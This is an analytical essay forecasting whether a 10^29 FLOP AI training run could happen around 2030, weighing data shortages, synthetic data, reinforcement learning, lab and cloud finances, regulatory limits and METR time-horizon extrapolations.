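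### Covering a tenfold shortage

A 30x-sparse model trained with 10^29 FLOP would want 2,000 trillion tokens. With 200 trillion available, the shortage is tenfold. The projection that assumes 200 trillion tokens splits the shortage equally between extra passes and extra parameters. The square root of 10 is about 3.2, so the developer makes 3.2 passes over the data and builds a model with 3.2 times the ideal number of active parameters, or 26 trillion. The total compute stays the same:

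6 × (2.6×10^13) × (6.3×10^14) ≈ 10^29 FLOP

The rule of splitting the shortage equally comes from a loose reading of Lovelace and colleagues, and other findings imply different splits. Chai and Xiong found that the best design keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters almost unchanged, which would mean a smaller model and nearly ten passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond some amount of compute, the number of passes should fall as the model grows. The equal split is a reasonable compromise, but it has little direct support.

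The extra parameters may also be a problem. Chai and Xiong found that repetition raises the loss by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z is the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. Their models were all dense, but the table applies the formula to sparse models using total parameters, as the results of Jha and colleagues suggest. It assumes 200 trillion unique tokens and an equal split.

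| Design | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes | Estimated rise in loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 40 tokens per parameter | 41 trillion | 41 trillion | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| 8x sparsity | 31 trillion | 250 trillion | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| 30x sparsity | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 3.2 | 0.2 |

A rise of 0.2 would probably outweigh what the run would gain from its extra compute. But the formula may well exaggerate the harm to sparse models. Jha and colleagues trained a model with 244 million total parameters that reached the same value of z after eight passes over 200 million tokens, and sparse models still outperformed dense ones at that point. It is safer to conclude that a data shortage weakens the case for extreme sparsity.

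Chai and Xiong also found that, for a fixed dataset, extra compute eventually stops reducing loss, however a developer uses it. With 1 billion unique tokens, this happened at about 300 million parameters and 5.6 passes over the data. If the same proportions held for 200 trillion tokens, a dense model would keep improving up to about 4×10^29 FLOP. But the best ratio of parameters to data was already falling slightly as datasets grew, so the true limit could be several times lower, which would put it close to 10^29 FLOP.

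### Synthetic data

Developers can also have existing models write new training data. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer keeps only those that pass the tests. Epoch AI thinks the same approach may extend to research papers and stories, because judging one is often easier than writing it. AI models would have to judge these, since there is no simple test of their quality.

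The cost looks manageable. Suppose the new model will use ten times as much training compute as the model that writes its data. The older model then has about a third as many parameters, since the best size grows with the square root of compute. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and Epoch AI assumes that the older model must reason at length, at ten times the usual cost, to write text good enough for the new one. Generating all D tokens therefore takes

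2 × (N / 3.2) × 10 × D ≈ 6ND

which is as much as training the new model on them. Replacing all the data for a 10^29 FLOP run would double the bill. Filling part of the gap would cost proportionally less, and many separate data centres could share the writing.

It is less clear whether synthetic data is good enough. Models trained mostly on the output of other models can get worse with each generation, a problem called model collapse, and imperfect checks let errors through. In 2024 Epoch AI found the evidence mixed and left synthetic data out of its range. It also noted that nobody had yet shown the method working at scale in pretraining a frontier model. Developers have since had two years to work on the problem, but they publish little about what goes into their datasets.

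Repetition may also work better at this stage than in ordinary pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model learning from long written-out solutions can gain more from repeating a small set of them than from seeing a larger set.

### The claim that data stops runs at 2×10^27 FLOP

One analysis that doubts AI reasoning in text can become superhuman argues that a lack of data limits efficient pretraining to about 2×10^27 FLOP, only about twice the size of GPT-6 Astra's run. It estimates that all Facebook posts contain about 140 trillion tokens and that other public sources are about as scarce. It doesn't show how it gets from there to a limit on compute, but the figure is what 280 trillion tokens would allow at 240 tokens per active parameter with a single pass over the data:

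C = 6D² / r = 6 × (2.8×10^14)² / 240 ≈ 2×10^27 FLOP

Since the limit grows with the square of the number of tokens, fairly modest changes in the assumptions raise it a great deal.

| Assumptions | Training tokens | Largest compute-optimal run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30x sparsity, one pass | 280 trillion | 2×10^27 |
| 8x sparsity, one pass | 280 trillion | 4×10^27 |
| Dense at 40 tokens per parameter, one pass | 280 trillion | 1.2×10^28 |
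| 30x sparsity, four passes | 1,120 trillion | 3×10^28 |
| 30x sparsity, four passes, and twice the unique data | 2,240 trillion | 1.3×10^29 |
| Dense at 40 tokens per parameter, four passes | 1,120 trillion | 1.9×10^29 |

Four passes over the data raise the limit sixteenfold. Doubling the unique data, whether with video, user data or synthetic text, raises it another fourfold. The table counts repeated tokens as equal to new ones, which slightly overstates their value for a dense model and overstates it more for a 30x-sparse one. But the original claim rules out any repetition, which the experiments contradict.

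A developer can also train past the compute-optimal point by making the model larger than ideal, so that point is not a hard limit, as the claim implies. Each extra FLOP just improves the model less. The projection behind the equal-split rule includes a guess that a 4.5-fold shortage of data would reduce a run's effective compute by about a third. If that is right, the loss would matter less than the choice between a run of 10^28 and one of 10^29 FLOP.

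The claim is partly right, because unique data runs short well before 10^29 FLOP. At 30x sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, 200 trillion unique tokens are enough for a single-pass run of only 10^27 FLOP, about what the largest runs of 2026 used. Epoch AI's limits are higher, at 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP, because they assume dense models trained at the Chinchilla ratio. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the 400 trillion tokens at the bottom of Epoch's range would support only 4×10^27 FLOP.

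### Spending the compute on reinforcement learning

RL needs problems and a way to check answers, but the model writes its own training text, so a developer could put much of a 10^29 FLOP run into RL without finding more human data. If the developer splits the compute equally between pretraining and RL, the ideal amount of pretraining data at 30x sparsity falls from 2,000 to 1,400 trillion tokens, and the model has about 16 trillion active parameters. At 8 FLOP per parameter for writing a token and learning from it, the RL half of the compute covers about 400 trillion tokens of attempts. If an attempt averages 100,000 tokens and the model tries each problem 1,000 times, the developer needs about 4 million problems. The developer would then be short of problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and come with reliable checks, rather than short of text.

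That use of compute is worthwhile only if RL keeps improving the model. Sceptics in 2025 thought RL mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a study that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Longer RL training didn't raise that number, which suggests that RL made correct answers more frequent without making new problems solvable. In another experiment, fine-tuning on just 1,000 written-out solutions brought ordinary models close to the level of RL-trained ones, which would be surprising if RL taught models much that was new.

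There are good reasons not to treat this as a permanent limit. The study covered only 150 to 450 training steps, and a base model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right answer by luck. RL has also clearly created abilities in other settings, such as when AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any person purely by playing against itself. RL can't reward a success that never happens, but practice on easier problems can make the model succeed occasionally on harder ones, and it can then learn from those successes.

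Later developments favour the optimists, though they don't settle the question. When *Slowdown After 2028* appeared, there was no public evidence that RL was useful beyond a modest scale. Two months later, xAI released Grok 4 and said it had scaled RL to about the level of pretraining. OpenAI named RL alongside pretraining as one of its big bets for GPT-6 Astra. Companies probably wouldn't keep spending at that scale if the gains had stopped early. But base models improved over the same period, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from RL by comparing successive releases. A better test would be to give base models from 2026 hundreds of attempts at problems that their RL-trained versions can solve.

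RL is valuable even if it only draws out abilities a model already has. A model that finds the right answer once in 400 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt was right, but RL can make it right most of the time. For research at a superhuman level, checking answers may be the harder constraint. A computer can test a program in seconds, but finding out whether a new idea in alignment research works may take weeks of experiments and some human judgement. RL on such problems would use a lot of compute for each thing the model learned, and developers could not speed it up just by adding chips.

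## Who would pay for such a run, and who might stop it

Even if power, chips and data allow a run of 10^29 FLOP around 2030, the hardware to do it in three months would cost about $300 billion, which no company would spend on a single model. But the run would use that hardware for only a small part of its working life, so its share of the cost might be around $15 billion. The run therefore depends less on its own price than on whether AI companies earn enough to keep the hardware busy before and after it. Of the deliberate limits under consideration, only a law or a court order could stop the run outright, and neither exists yet.

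### The argument that the money runs out

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argued in May 2025 that training runs would soon cost more than anyone could afford. He estimated the cost of the largest training system in each chip generation, including chips, networking and buildings. Blackwell is Nvidia's generation between the H100 and Rubin.

| Year | Largest training system | Cost | Largest run at 16-bit (FLOP) |
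|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3×10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene | $22–28 billion | 4×10^27 |
| 2028 | on trend | $140 billion | 5×10^28 |
| 2030 | on trend | $770 billion | 6×10^29 |

The last run size is calculated from Nesov's growth rate rather than given by him. The computing speed of the largest system grew about 160-fold between GPT-4's in 2022 and Abilene's in 2026, or 3.55x a year. Chips that deliver more computing per dollar accounted for about 1.4x a year, and bigger budgets for the rest. Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible, but thought a $770 billion one probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, growth in computing speed slows to 1.4x a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

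The argument is less damaging to a 10^29 FLOP run than it first appears, because the $770 billion system that Nesov ruled out could do a run six times that size. If a developer built the $140 billion system in 2028 and budgets then froze, growth of 1.4x a year would double the largest run in two years, reaching 10^29 FLOP in about 2030. If budgets froze at the 2026 level instead, the same run would come around 2035 or 2036. On Nesov's numbers, most of the difference comes from the step from a $25 billion system to a $140 billion one.

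Commenters under the post disputed the 1.4x. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three, and would happen only once. He later estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre.

Another commenter estimated growth from supply. If chip production grows 1.3x a year and chips improve 1.2x a year, available compute grows 1.56x a year, whatever happens to prices. Nesov's estimate was similar because he accepted that the largest AI companies would keep getting richer. If investment grows 1.1x a year and a dollar buys 1.4x as much compute each year, compute grows 1.54x a year. But he expected a rougher path, with a crash in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

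A third commenter argued the opposite, that even 1.4x would be too high if chipmakers' sales stopped growing. Chips improve partly because chipmakers spend heavily on research, and their research budgets would stop growing too.

### A newer projection based on power

In 2026 Nesov published another projection, which starts from electricity instead of money. It estimates how much computing power a leading lab will have at the end of each year, assumes that the lab uses a quarter to a third of it for three months of pretraining, and converts this to FLOP at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

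| Year of model | Lab's total power a year earlier | Power for pretraining | Chips | Pretraining run at 8-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell or Trainium 2 | 6×10^27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2×10^28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8×10^28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 10^29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman, the generation after Rubin | 2.2×10^29 |

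The total for 2027 leaves out capacity that cloud companies themselves use to serve the lab's models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides some independent support for the next step, to 10 GW. It reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The later totals follow SemiAnalysis's estimate of how fast the world's AI compute will grow, so they depend on an industry forecast several years ahead.

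Nesov's outlook has become less optimistic, although the estimate has risen from 5×10^28 FLOP for the system of 2028 to 8×10^28 for a model of 2029. The old figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the new one is for 8-bit, which Rubin does 4.4 times faster. At 16-bit, the 2029 run would be only about 1.8×10^28 FLOP, around a third of the earlier figure.

The new projection also allows for the time between building a system and finishing a model on it. Its 2027 run would use about as many chips as the Abilene site holds, while the old argument had a run of that size in 2026. At 16-bit precision, the run would total 3×10^27 FLOP, compared with 4×10^27 before, and about half of the difference comes from training for 3 months instead of 3.5. The projections diverge mainly after 2027, because the sites that companies announced in 2025 pointed to training systems of about 2 GW in 2028, not the 5 GW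 that the trend required.

Nesov has also relaxed his limit on spending. In a later comment under the 2025 post, he put the cost of an Nvidia data centre at about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 5 GW for the 2029 model would cost $250 billion and the 11 GW for the 2031 model $550 billion, both well above the $140 billion he had called borderline. These figures conflict with his earlier limit less than it seems, because in the new projection the training hardware is part of a much larger fleet that also serves the lab's customers.

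Growth still slows in the new projection, but later. Training runs grow about 4x a year from 2026 to 2029 and 1.7x a year from 2029 to 2031, close to the rates Nesov and his commenters had argued about.

### Serving users, experiments and final runs

In this projection, the share of power given to pretraining matters as much as the total power. A lab divides its compute between serving users, running experiments and the final training runs that produce its models. Serving users brings in money immediately. The lab runs experiments to learn which methods will work at a larger scale, and if it skimps on them, it risks wasting the final run.

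According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and final runs. In 2024, R&D had a larger share, and most of that R&D compute went to experiments and other research. Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for R&D than OpenAI does. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

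The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra, suggests that labs use a smaller share of their compute for final runs than Nesov assumes. Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do about 1.1×10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, so Astra used less than a tenth of that capacity, or about a fifth if OpenAI trained at 16-bit. If labs kept using a tenth of their power for the largest run, the projection would give 4×10^28 FLOP in 2030 and 8×10^28 in 2031, and the first run of 10^29 would slip to about 2032. This is a rough check based on one model, but it shows that the 2030 date requires labs to concentrate their compute more than OpenAI seems to have done for Astra.

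Labs have a strong commercial reason not to concentrate their compute on one training run. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Less than $3 billion of compute went to serving customers, so each dollar spent on that compute brought in more than $5 of revenue. An additional dollar would bring in less than the average, and only if more customers were waiting. But while demand exceeds supply, a lab that devotes a quarter of its chips to one model for three months gives up revenue worth several times what those chips cost over that time.

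### How much of the world's compute the labs have

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%, and the total was 20 to 30% with xAI included. The five best-equipped developers, which also include the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

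A 90-day run of 10^29 FLOP at 8-bit precision needs about 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the world had in operation at the time. If the world's total tripled each year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about 430 million by the end of 2028. A lab with an eighth of that would have 54 million, and the run would need 30% of them. This share is close to the one in Nesov's projection, which is mildly reassuring because the two calculations start from different data.

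The leading labs' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. OpenAI's quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together have 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

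### The price of one run

The two sensible ways to price a run give figures that differ by a factor of twenty. The first is to add up the cost of everything the run needs. A 90-day run on Rubin GPUs at 8-bit precision needs about 6 GW, which at $50 billion per gigawatt comes to $300 billion. Van Berkel's range of $35 to 60 billion for a 1 GW site would give $210 to 360 billion.

The second is to charge the run only for the months it uses the chips. It would take about 35 billion H100-equivalent hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per hour in 2024. If chips keep providing about 30% more computing per dollar each year, the price will be around $0.40 per hour by 2030.

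| Method | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, 90 days at 8-bit | 6 GW of Rubin | $300 billion |
| Whole system, nine months at 8-bit | 2 GW of Rubin | $100 billion |
| Whole system, 90 days at 16-bit | 28 GW of Rubin | $1.4 trillion |
| Rental at 8-bit, 2024 price | 35 billion hours at $1.95 | $68 billion |
| Rental at 8-bit, 2030 price on trend | 35 billion hours at $0.40 | $14 billion |

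The last figure can be checked against the first. Of the $50 billion per gigawatt, about $34 billion is for computing equipment and the rest is for buildings and infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years, the buildings and infrastructure last fifteen, and electricity costs $0.6 billion per gigawatt per year, then three months' use of a 6 GW system costs about $13 billion before any profit for the owner.

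Actual rental prices don't follow a smooth trend. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they had risen about 30% that year as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the 300,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. By December the market seemed to have loosened, and a headline in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) refers to unsold servers and falling rental rates.

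Neither method covers the experiments that precede a run. If those experiments still take more compute than the final runs, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, developing the model would cost at least twice the rental figure.

At $14 billion, the run would cost less than a third of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so a large lab could afford it. But someone has to build 6 GW of suitable hardware first, and will do so only if customers are likely to pay to use it for the other four or five years of its life.

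### Whether the labs can earn enough

A lab would need 28 GW in total to do the 2030 run in Nesov's projection. OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, so it paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, 28 GW would cost about $360 billion a year.

OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). It would have to nearly double every year to cover $360 billion by the end of 2029. Revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was almost 20% below its projections. The Information reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run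 rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

Anthropic's finances are much stronger. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, whereas at the end of 2025 it was spending more on compute than it took in. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $60 billion.

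But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, of which 70% are non-cancellable. Forlini (2026) puts the planned spending at up to $567 billion, and Downing puts the chip contracts at $800 billion, presumably because they count different agreements. On any of these totals, the company has bet on years of rapid revenue growth. Anthropic will have to pay for much of the capacity whether or not it has customers for it. This makes a very large run more likely in one respect, because if demand disappoints, training a bigger model might be one of the better uses for idle chips, as long as the company can still afford to run them.

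### Whether the cloud companies will keep building

The labs rent most of their hardware, so they also depend on the companies that build it. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Most of this comes from a few firms. Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year before, and plan to spend $720 to 740 billion in the whole year. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion, more than the $140 billion that Nesov thought borderline for a training system in 2028.

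In June 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that the companies couldn't keep funding this growth in spending with their own money. Since the release of GPT-4, capital spending by the four companies and Oracle had grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in before investment) had grown 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

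王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives the free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) for that quarter as −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. The total is about −$26 billion, excluding Oracle, whose spending had already overtaken its cash flow. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier. Alphabet's figure includes a European fine of $5.2 billion and the cost of building up stocks of its own chips for sale, so it may overstate the trend.

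Meta's shares fell 7%, which Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, took as a sign of growing doubt about data centre spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, their worst day ever, though Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also mentions worries about slower growth in search. Microsoft's shares rose after its cloud business grew 48%.

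The companies hardly changed their plans. Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion, and Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts. Revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in a year. For now, the shortfall has changed the source of the companies' funding more than the amount. FactSet (2026) found that new debt rose from 9% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June.

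Borrowing makes the build-up more fragile, because lenders can change their minds faster than customers do. 王 reports that S&P, the credit rating agency, doesn't expect the six largest builders' cash flow to recover until 2029, about when somebody would have to be building the system for a 10^29 FLOP run. But the build-up wouldn't collapse if the companies had to go back to financing it themselves. According to Fortune (2026), JPMorgan expects the large technology companies to spend over $1.1 trillion in 2027 and to have operating cash flow of over $900 billion. If lenders and shareholders provided nothing further, these companies would have to cut that spending by about a fifth, which would affect its growth more than its level.

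The table shows how slower growth would change the date. Each row starts from the projected run of 6×10^27 FLOP in 2027, which needs little more than hardware that already exists.

| What happens to spending after 2027 | Growth of the largest run | First run of 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Labs grow as Nesov projects | about 2.6x a year | 2030 |
| Spending grows with cash flow, at 23% a year | 1.7x a year | 2032 |
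| Chip production grows 1.3x a year and chips improve 1.2x | 1.56x a year | 2033 |
| Spending stays flat | 1.4x a year | 2035 |

A severe crash could delay the run beyond all of these dates, and a lab could bring it forward by giving one run a larger share of its compute. A shortage of data might also persuade developers that the money would be better spent elsewhere. But only a quite pessimistic forecast of AI revenue puts the date after the mid-2030s, so a lack of money seems more likely to delay the run than to prevent it.

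### Deliberate limits

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

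The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The small effect is unsurprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the announcement doesn't bind its competitors. Even if every later model were delayed by the full six weeks, a run planned for 2030 would still happen in 2030. The pause on releases might matter more if it lasted, because an unreleased model brings in no revenue from customers to fund the next one.

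Anthropic could choose a much longer delay. Its share filing describes a trust of people with no financial stake in the company who can generally elect a majority of the board, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' interests. But the non-cancellable contracts, $441 billion by Tully's count, would make a long pause very expensive. A voluntary limit could stop a 10^29 FLOP run only if every developer able to do one accepted the limit and kept to it for years.

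A lawsuit could bind several developers at once. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, an article in Claims Journal, describes a case that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, the same five developers that Epoch AI tracks as the best equipped. An order against them would cover nearly every company that might do the run by 2030. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of the technology. A court would have to accept that general business law allows it to halt an industry, which seems unlikely, and the companies would certainly appeal.

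The most direct obstacle would be the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. According to Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. The pause would stop a 10^29 FLOP run in the United States, where most of the largest known sites are. Developers elsewhere would need years to assemble comparable hardware, especially in China, where advanced chips are scarce. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That version might leave the run legal, since it concerns what developers do with a model rather than the amount of compute used to train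 it.

Congress has several years to act before anyone is likely to be ready for a run of this size, so the bill's present status is weak evidence of what the law will be in 2030. Some people would also want any limit to allow the run. A general ban would stop models that reason in readable text as well as opaque ones, but a planned slowdown, such as the one in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, could in principle permit a large run under supervision.

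## How much compute a superhuman text-reasoning model would need

Supply estimates put the largest training run of 2030 at around 10^29 FLOP. Whether that is enough for the slowdown plan's AI researcher, which would reason in readable text, depends on how ability grows with compute, and the evidence on that is much weaker. The pessimistic argument relies on an October 2025 extrapolation that put the requirement at 6.6×10^29 FLOP of pretraining. Reasonable changes to the extrapolation's assumptions give values from 3×10^28 to 4×10^31. The extrapolation also counts gains from better algorithms as gains from larger runs. Separating the two suggests that the requirement is falling and could match the compute of the largest projected runs around 2029 or 2030, if the rest of the method is sound.

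### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The extrapolation uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

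METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, or h / 4^(1/b). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

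The curve averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but recently they have doubled about every four months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

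The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using in May 2026. When it enlarged that set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the others (METR, 2026).

### From GPT-2 to a superhuman coder

The October 2025 extrapolation estimates how large a base model must be before RL can turn it into a superhuman coder. AI 2027 defines this as an AI that does all the coding work of a leading lab's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. The slowdown plan needs a superhuman researcher, which is harder to achieve, so even a correct estimate would give only the minimum size for the base model.

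It starts from six models and their 50% horizons:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9×10^21 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6×10^24 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2×10^26 | 30 minutes |

It then works backward from the milestone:

- A superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of at least one working month, or 160 hours.
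- The 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so it must be 800 hours.
- RL can multiply a base model's horizon by at most 20, so the base model needs a horizon of 40 hours.

The factor of 20 is the least certain step in the extrapolation. It rests on a guess that OpenAI could have built a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 with a horizon of up to 195 minutes, 6.5 times that of the base model. This guess is based on GPT-5's horizon, taken as 165 minutes, and on pairs such as o3 and o4-mini, where the larger model's horizon was about 1.2 times the smaller one's. xAI had scaled RL on Grok 4 to the level of pretraining and reached only 110 minutes. The inference is that RL had already produced about two thirds of its possible gain on a logarithmic scale. That leaves another factor of two to three, for a total of up to 20.

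A standard least-squares line through the logarithms of the six points reproduces the published result. The horizon grows as compute to the power 0.60, and a base horizon of 40 hours requires 6.6×10^29 FLOP, with a 95% interval from 1.8×10^27 to 2.4×10^32 FLOP. These figures cover only pretraining, and the extrapolation assumes a similar amount of compute for RL.

A line through just the first and last models is easier to check by hand. From GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, compute grew 105,000-fold and the horizon 900-fold, which makes the exponent ln(900)/ln(105,000) ≈ 0.59. Going from 30 minutes to 40 hours is an 80-fold increase, so the compute must grow by

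80^(1/0.59) ≈ 1,700

and 1,700 × 2×10^26 ≈ 3.4×10^29 FLOP. This is half the published figure, a trivial difference given the width of the interval.

### What the interval implies

The extrapolation goes on to treat 6.6×10^29 FLOP as necessary and concludes that AI reasoning in text is unlikely to reach the milestone. Its own interval supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the requirement has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. An interval from 1.8×10^27 to 2.4×10^32 then has a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance that a given run is large enough is:

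| Largest pretraining run that happens | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 2×10^27 FLOP, the extrapolation's own data limit | 3% |
| 10^29 FLOP | 26% |
| 2×10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of what is feasible | 35% |

If half the compute of a 10^29 FLOP run went to RL, its chance would fall to about 20%.

So the dispute about training data matters a good deal, because it moves the chance of success from 3% to about a third. Proving that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP is feasible would still leave the odds at nearly two to one against it being enough. Proving that nobody will get past 10^29 FLOP would still leave about a one in four chance that a smaller run would be enough.

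These probabilities shouldn't be taken too seriously. The published interval closely matches the standard prediction interval for a line through six points, so it reflects only how far those points scatter around the line. It doesn't account for errors in the 160 hours, the factor of five or the factor of 20, or for the possibility that the line bends over the next three and a half orders of magnitude.

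### How much the answer moves

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the least-squares method, except where it says otherwise.

| Change | Required pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6×10^29 |
| Leave out GPT-2 | 3×10^28 |
| RL multiplies the horizon by 60, not 20 | 1.1×10^29 |
| RL multiplies it by only 6.5 | 4×10^30 |
| The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, not a fifth | 2×10^30 |
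| The milestone needs an 80% horizon of one working year | 4×10^31 |
| GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10^25 FLOP (end-point line) | 5×10^28 |
| GPT-4.5 took 6×10^26 FLOP (end-point line) | 2×10^30 |

Leaving out GPT-2 lowers the compute estimate twentyfold because the later models improved faster per unit of compute. GPT-2 barely completed any of the tasks, so a forecaster could reasonably argue that its results are irrelevant to models that work for hours.

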